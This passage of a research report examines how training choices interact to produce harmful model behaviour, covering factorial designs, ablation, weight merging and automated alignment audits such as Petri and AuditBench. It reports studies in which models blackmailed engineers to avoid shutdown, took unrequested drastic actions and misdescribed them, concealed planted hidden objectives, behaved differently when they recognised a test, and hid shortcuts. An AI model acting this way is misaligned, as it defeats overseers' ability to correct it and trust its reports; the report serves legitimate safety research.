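The design also leaves no spare runs for measuring noise. The analysis estimates 16 unknowns (the overall average, five main effects and ten interactions) from 16 results, so it fits them perfectly however noisy they are. Clinical trials can measure noise by assigning several people to each combination. The review *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that tested six changes to the feedback given to hospital staff, using 32 of the 64 combinations. It had 638 participants,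 so about 20 people saw each combination, and the differences among those 20 showed how noisy the results were. A developer who trains one model per combination has the equivalent of one participant per group, however many prompts the model answers.

The choice of half matters too. If a developer plans to release a model with all five changes, the half containing combinations with an odd number of changes includes that model but leaves out the unchanged recipe.

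### Results from experiments that varied several factors

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, ran this 16-run design on small language models and repeated every run with a second seed. The five choices were changes to architecture and optimiser, and the outcome was how well the models predicted text. The experiment therefore tests the method but provides no evidence about harm.

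Four of the changes reduced the prediction loss on average, by between 0.019 and 0.098. The fifth, a gate on the attention layers, reduced the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the original recipe, but its average effect across the 16 combinations was close to zero. A developer who tested the gate only on its own would have overestimated how much it helped in combination with the other changes.

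Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly add up, but some interactions are not small compared with the gains. Six of the ten interactions exceeded the noise. In the largest, a new optimiser reduced the loss by about 0.063 without a certain change to the attention layers and by 0.038 with it, assuming that three-way interactions are negligible. Sengupta needed the second seed to find the weaker effects. With one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, which gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs. The repeated runs gave a lower estimate of 0.0036, because real effects had caused much of the spread.

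Fraser and colleagues measured compliance with unsafe requests, which is closer to harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned two models on each of two harmless instruction sets, using five random seeds per combination, and tested each model after every pass through the data. Compliance rose in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the model, the data and the number of passes. When they instead trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose far less or fell at first. The content of the answers therefore mattered more than fine-tuning itself.

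The clearest sign that training stages interact comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They pretrained small models on artificial sequences in which every task had two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. They then taught each model the aligned answers, fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one subject, and measured how far these spread to other subjects. For a task that was easy for the model, the spread stayed between 15% and 18% however much misaligned text the pretraining had included. For a hard task, more misaligned text in pretraining raised the spread from about 7% to 15%. The effect of pretraining therefore depended on the task, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. But the "misaligned" answers had no harmful meaning, so the result concerns how trained behaviour spreads and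 may not hold for real misconduct.

Askin and colleagues also separated the effects of a teacher model and the training data, using real language. They kept a misaligned teacher fixed and changed the material on which it scored the student's answers. The teacher largely determined which kinds of task the misalignment affected, while the data determined how much of it transferred to the student. Checking only the teacher or only the data would predict the student's behaviour poorly.

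In their pretraining experiments, Tice and colleagues varied when a model saw documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Documents added late had the largest effect before post-training, but that pattern did not clearly persist afterwards.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The usual alternative to a factorial experiment is ablation. A developer with ten training choices trains one model with all ten and ten more that each leave one out, or 11 runs in total. This works well if a single choice is responsible for the behaviour, as OpenAI's Nerdy reward may have been for the goblins.

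Ablation, which removes one ingredient at a time, fails if several ingredients can substitute for one another. Suppose a model becomes harmful whenever any two of three ingredients are present. Removing one leaves the other two, so the model stays harmful and none of the three appears to be a cause. Training with each ingredient alone doesn't reveal the problem either, because no single ingredient makes the model harmful. If any two of the changes in OpenAI's April 2025 update would have made ChatGPT flatter its users, ablation would not have identified any of them as a cause.

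When either of two causes would produce an effect alone, removing just one leaves the effect in place. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who study the inside of language models by switching off one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. Removing training ingredients one at a time has the same problem, and the remedy is to remove them in pairs as well. Testing every pair takes three more runs for three ingredients but 45 for ten.

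Measuring rates, rather than only checking whether the model stays under a threshold, can reduce the problem. In the report's first worked example, the full recipe gives a rate of 55.8%, and removing any one of the three pressures lowers it to 20.2%. All three reduced recipes would still fail a 5% threshold, so a pass/fail test wouldn't show that the removals had any effect. The measured rates show that each removal lowers the log-odds by 1.61, the same amount each pressure adds by itself. The problem remains when the ingredients are true substitutes, because removing one then leaves the rate unchanged.

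*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reviews earlier work on model components and reports that the remaining parts can compensate for a missing one, and that retraining without a component can lead to a different conclusion from simply removing it. Undoing a change in the finished model is cheaper than retraining without it, but may therefore give a different result.

### Smaller models

Small models make full factorial designs practical, but the results apply to large models only if they respond to the same combinations in the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally affected small and large models similarly, even when the large model took 175 times as much computation to train. The agreement sometimes broke down when the small model was much smaller than that.

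Harmful behaviour is harder to predict from small models. König and colleagues point out that a small model cannot reveal a behaviour that appears only above a certain size, and that only larger training runs can confirm whether a result transfers. Emergent misalignment from insecure code was nearly absent in weaker models. In the experiments on exploitable users, larger models did less harm in one setting and more in two others, so results from a small model could be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its magnitude.

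Researchers can also fine-tune an existing model instead of changing its pretraining. This takes less compute, but it may measure a different effect. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. Fine-tuning usually repeats the same examples several times, while pretraining shows most of them once, so models memorise more of the fine-tuning data. Researchers who use fine-tuning as a stand-in therefore tend to overestimate how much private information a model would leak from its pretraining data.

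The settings of a small experiment can change its conclusion. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, changed which version produced the better model. They recommend training small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 data recipes, this raised the rank correlation between the small model's results and those of a carefully tuned larger model to above 0.95.

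This remedy is good for ranking datasets but could be a poor one for finding interactions. Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by approximating the effect of a single update. Applied to two datasets at once, their approximation becomes

change in test loss ≈ −η v·(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2)(g₁ + g₂)ᵀH(g₁ + g₂).

Here η is the learning rate, g₁ and g₂ are the slopes of the training loss on each dataset, v is the slope of the test loss, and H describes how the test loss curves. The first term is the sum of two separate effects. The second, when expanded, includes η²g₁ᵀHg₂, which depends on both datasets and is therefore their interaction. Dividing the learning rate by ten makes the separate effects ten times smaller but the interaction a hundred times smaller. A very low learning rate would therefore make the effects of training choices appear to add up even if they interact strongly at normal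 settings.

### Merging separately trained changes

Merging reduces the number of training runs needed to test combinations. The developer trains one model for each change, always from the same starting point, and records the resulting difference in the weights. Adding the differences for any group of changes to the starting weights gives an estimate of the model that joint training would have produced. With ten changes, ten training runs can stand in for all 1,024 combinations, although each merged model still needs testing.

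The method assumes that changes to the weights add up. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports experiments that support this for separate datasets, as long as the changes are small. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) found that suitably merged models predicted text about as well as models trained on the full mixture, and that the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. *MergeMix* (2026) reports similar agreement on mathematics and coding tests when the proportions of the two kinds of data varied. These studies measured general ability, so they provide little evidence about rare or harmful behaviour.

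Merging separately trained models can reveal some interactions. Behaviour doesn't depend on the weights in a simple way, so two weight changes that are harmless alone may produce a harmful model when a developer adds them together. But merging will miss interactions that arise during training. If one training change makes a harmful answer common enough to appear during reinforcement learning and another rewards it, joint training will reinforce the answer, while a model trained with only the second change may never write it. Merging also misses how one reward can weaken another through GRPO's rescaling.

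A developer can check for this by training a few combinations jointly, especially those that look dangerous in the hazard analysis or the merged models, and comparing each jointly trained model with its merged version. A gap larger than the variation between repeated runs would suggest that the changes affect one another during training.

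## What alignment audits vary and what they hold fixed

When retraining is too expensive, a developer can still run an alignment audit, a structured search for unintended or harmful tendencies in a finished model. An audit can show how the model behaves when conditions of use combine, such as when a user is both sad and mistaken, but it can seldom show which combination of training pressures caused that behaviour.

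The earlier example of a chatbot judging a poor business plan shows why. Suppose the previous version used weights of 0.8 for the main reward, which favours honesty by 1.0, and 0.3 for the user reward, which favours flattery by 1.5. The combined reward favoured honesty by 0.35, and the model flattered 2.9% of the time. Lowering the main weight to 0.5 cuts that margin to 0.05 and raises flattery to 37.8%. Raising the user weight to 0.5 instead has the same effect. However many times an auditor asked about the plan, the answers would not show which change the company had made.

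An auditor might be able to tell the two recipes apart with other prompts. On a subject where the user reward neither raised nor lowered the score for flattery, the model with the weaker main reward would flatter 0.7% of the time and the other model 0.03%. But the auditor would have to know how each reward scores answers to choose that subject and interpret the result.

### Automated auditors

Models can do far more things than researchers can check by hand, which is why Anthropic turned to automated auditing. It released an open-source tool called Petri in October 2025. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, in which an audit has three steps:

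1. A researcher describes a scenario in a short paragraph, for example to test whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode.
2. A language model called the auditor invents the user, writes the system prompt and talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns. It makes up the results of any tools, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.
3. Another language model, the judge, scores the conversation for traits such as deception or sycophancy.

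Alignment audits hold only the model under test and the scoring rules fixed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a January update with 181 scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario with two different auditors and had three judges score every conversation, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model. Long, varied conversations can expose behaviour that a fixed list of questions would miss. For instance, Grok 4 often took drastic actions that nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when the auditor asked about them.

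Petri is much less useful for finding out which conditions matter. The auditor changes the user, the stakes, the tools and the wording all at once, without running a matching conversation in which only one of them differs. The warmth experiments, by contrast, tested every question with and without each emotional cue. A researcher could get the same kind of comparison from Petri by choosing two conditions and writing four versions of each scenario, one with both conditions, two with only one of them, and one with neither.

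Petri's scores also depend on the mix of scenarios, which Anthropic calls largely arbitrary, so they are useful mainly for comparing models on the same set. Even those comparisons can be misleading. In a set of Petri case studies, Anthropic warns that it was deliberately searching for failures and often tailored the details to particular models. A model may therefore have a low failure rate only because nobody found a scenario that triggers the failure.

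Anthropic did test one combination systematically, though it concerned the audit and not the training. Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in real use. Anthropic tried two remedies: rewriting the scenarios to be more realistic, and adding a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Among Claude models, the new scenarios alone reduced remarks about being in a test by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. If each remedy removed the same proportion with or without the other, the combined reduction would be 50.8%, so they barely got in each other's way. (Medians don't multiply exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

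As a side effect of greater realism, several models took fewer unrequested actions. Anthropic's reading of the conversations suggests that some had missed the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among more mundane material. A lower score after such a change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is safer.

Petri 3.0, from May 2026, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the model under test separately. It also connects to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company would control it.

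An add-on called Dish holds fixed more of the conditions that an audit would otherwise vary. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the add-on audits a coding agent inside the software customers use, with the real system prompt and tools. This makes the results more relevant to the current product, but less informative about what would happen if the company changed the prompt or gave the agent another tool.

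### Models with a planted behaviour

Auditors of commercial models rarely find out what they missed, so researchers also test auditing methods on models in which they have planted a behaviour.

In an early game of this kind in 2025, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. But human teams are scarce, and they can't replay a game once they know the answer.

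In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model started from Llama 3.3 70B and had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Some had supervised fine-tuning on answers that did not reveal the behaviour. Others were trained with KTO, the method Williams and colleagues used to train on user ratings, with confessions marked as bad examples.

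The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Many generated openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
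| Many generated prompts with the start of the model's answer supplied | 51.6% |

Petri's low figure partly reflects its standard scenarios, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Petri's summaries did help the agent identify deference to users, which it found in 41 of 64 runs with them and in 17 without them. But they also distracted it from a hidden concern for animal welfare, which it identified in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries and in 60 without them.

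The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents and concealment from fine-tuning, compared with 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and KTO. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models, which implies only about 31% on the rest. An audit that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor knows something about the model's training.

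AuditBench includes every behaviour in all four combinations of its two planting methods and two hiding methods. But these combinations vary only how the test is built, and the researchers chose each behaviour in advance. No model in the set becomes harmful only because two innocuous ingredients are combined, and the agent has to name the behaviour, not its cause. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely from ordinary training. A benchmark for causes could include models that misbehave only after training on two particular datasets, and credit only auditors who identify both.

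Auditors can sometimes recover part of a model's training from the finished model. One AuditBench model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other people normally. When the agent made it write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training data. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained version and 14 of 16 on a conversation-trained one. The generated users show what one dataset contained, but not whether the behaviour needed anything else.

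### Pitting values against each other

Developers write specifications for their models' behaviour and use them in training. The principles in a specification may each be sensible and still conflict with one another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that no answer could satisfy without favouring one value over the other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also made two versions of each request in which the user leaned towards one of the values, a different one in each version. After they removed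 failed attempts, more than 410,000 requests remained.

Twelve finished models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

Disagreement between models was a useful warning sign that they had trouble following their specification. Zhang and colleagues had three language models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five answers failed the check, or were too ambiguous to pass, for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and for 5.1% of those on which OpenAI's models strongly disagreed. Some of the failures came from contradictions in the specification. For example, refusing a risky but possibly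 legitimate request broke the instruction to assume good intentions, but complying broke a safety rule. Each pair of checkers agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, which makes the exact rates uncertain but also suggests that the specification was unclear.

Of the methods here, this one comes closest to covering pairs systematically, but its 150,000 pairs are less than 3% of the roughly 5.5 million that 3,307 values can form. A random sample of that size is large enough to estimate how common conflicts are, but it will miss most individual conflicts. Calculating an interaction contrast would also require versions of each request that contain only one of the values or neither, and every request contains both.

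Zhang and colleagues varied the requests but did not change the trained models. They suggest that contradictory principles send inconsistent signals during training, which would explain why models trained on the same specification disagree. That is plausible, but OpenAI's five models also differed in size and in much of their training. Retraining one of them on a corrected specification would test the explanation directly.

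### Retraining to find a cause

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, investigates a cause more directly. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The paper considers three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, the behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks, or safety training might have left a gap. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat, so a model that had to act by itself, using tools, might have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI in dramatic stories.

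Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the test scenarios and in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

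Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a user about an ethical dilemma worked better. It matched the best result from the test-like examples with about a twenty-eighth of the data and produced the best overall misbehaviour score on a separate audit. The researchers also removed steps from the process that created these conversations. Misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19% when they removed the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. It rose to 2%, within the margin of error, when they removed the step that improved the users' questions.

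In October 2026, Google reported a similar problem. A misapplied training penalty reduced the number of shortcuts the model discussed openly, but that drop does not establish that the model took fewer shortcuts.

Kutasov and colleagues tested how training stages combine by putting four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. One version had received only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three had first trained on documents about the constitution, and then one received ordinary fine-tuning, one was fine-tuned on harmless behaviour, and one was fine-tuned on questions about the model's values. The benefits of the documents and the better fine-tuning survived reinforcement learning, and the researchers write that these benefits interacted positively with it.

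Two versions differ only in whether they had the documents, so comparing them gives evidence about the documents' effect. But no version had the better fine-tuning without the documents, so the experiment can't show whether the two strengthen each other.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the gap in safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. Their experiments make this likely but do not exclude the other explanations, because better safety data would probably help whatever the cause. The four-version comparison also included reinforcement learning only on harmlessness, so it could not show whether bad habits spread from reinforcement learning on coding or other work. Testing this would require another run that included those tasks.

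### What an outside auditor would need

Public reports on new models seldom settle such questions. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 compares it with GPT-4o. The two models differ in many ways besides GPT-5's new reward against sycophancy, so the drop in sycophancy can't be attributed to that reward alone. Kutasov and colleagues published their ablations in a separate research post and ran them mostly on older models. They describe training with and without a suspect environment as part of Anthropic's normal process, so the company presumably has more such results than it publishes.

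Outside reviewers have run into the same limits. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence can reassure a reviewer about a finished model, but it comes too late to help decide whether to release the model and doesn't identify causes.

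An auditor who wanted to find out which training pressures had combined would need four things.

| What the developer provides | What the auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to data, rewards and training order | Which changes went into the model together |
| Reward weights, and how much each reward contributed to the updates | Whether a new reward had weakened an older restraint |
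| Intermediate models | At which stage the behaviour appeared |
| Selected retraining | Whether the behaviour needs two changes at once |

Intermediate models probably offer the most benefit for the effort. They already exist at some point during training, and testing one takes no more work than testing the final model. Blank and colleagues used them to trace OLMo 3's sycophancy mainly to preference training. They also help with methods that examine a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others in which an agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. That agent inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions.

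Selected retraining can require fewer new training runs than it seems. For an update that makes two changes, the two-by-two experiment described earlier needs four models, and the company already has the previous version and the update itself. If it tested the changes separately before merging them, as OpenAI did in April 2025, it also has the two models with one change each and only needs to keep them. The auditor could then run a new test, for sycophancy or anything else, on all four. Repeated training runs would still be necessary if the differences were small.

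### What the rules provide

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed in December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. The companies also promised controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", with minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.

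These commitments provide for auditors but don't define what they may see. The published terms don't mention change logs, intermediate models or reward weights, so an auditor could meet them by testing only finished models. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the terms also set no deadline for the auditors to finish. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. The writer has a business interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

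The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained a model, including the main design choices and what they designed it to optimise, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and request technical access, including source code. The Commission could use these powers to obtain much of a change log and perhaps the reward weights. However, the Act does not specifically require developers to keep every intermediate model or to train new combinations for an auditor.

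### Cost and secrecy

Developers can object that all this would be expensive. That objection is hard to answer for pretraining the largest models, but it is weaker for post-training, where every version can start from the same pretrained model, and weaker still for keeping records and intermediate models. An auditor could also use smaller models and the designs described earlier that need fewer training runs to choose which few combinations to test at full scale.

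Secrecy is a more awkward problem. Reward weights and data recipes are commercially valuable, and a competitor could learn a lot about how to build the product from a detailed change log. Intermediate models without complete safety training could be dangerous if they leaked. An auditor could examine this material on the company's own computers, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the conclusions, but the public would then have to trust the auditor without being able to check the evidence.

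Some secrecy also makes audits better. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so the scenarios could not have been in their pretraining data. An auditor likewise has good reason to withhold some scenarios from the developer, and to choose which combinations the developer retrains, because a developer choosing for itself could pick pairs it already expected to be harmless.
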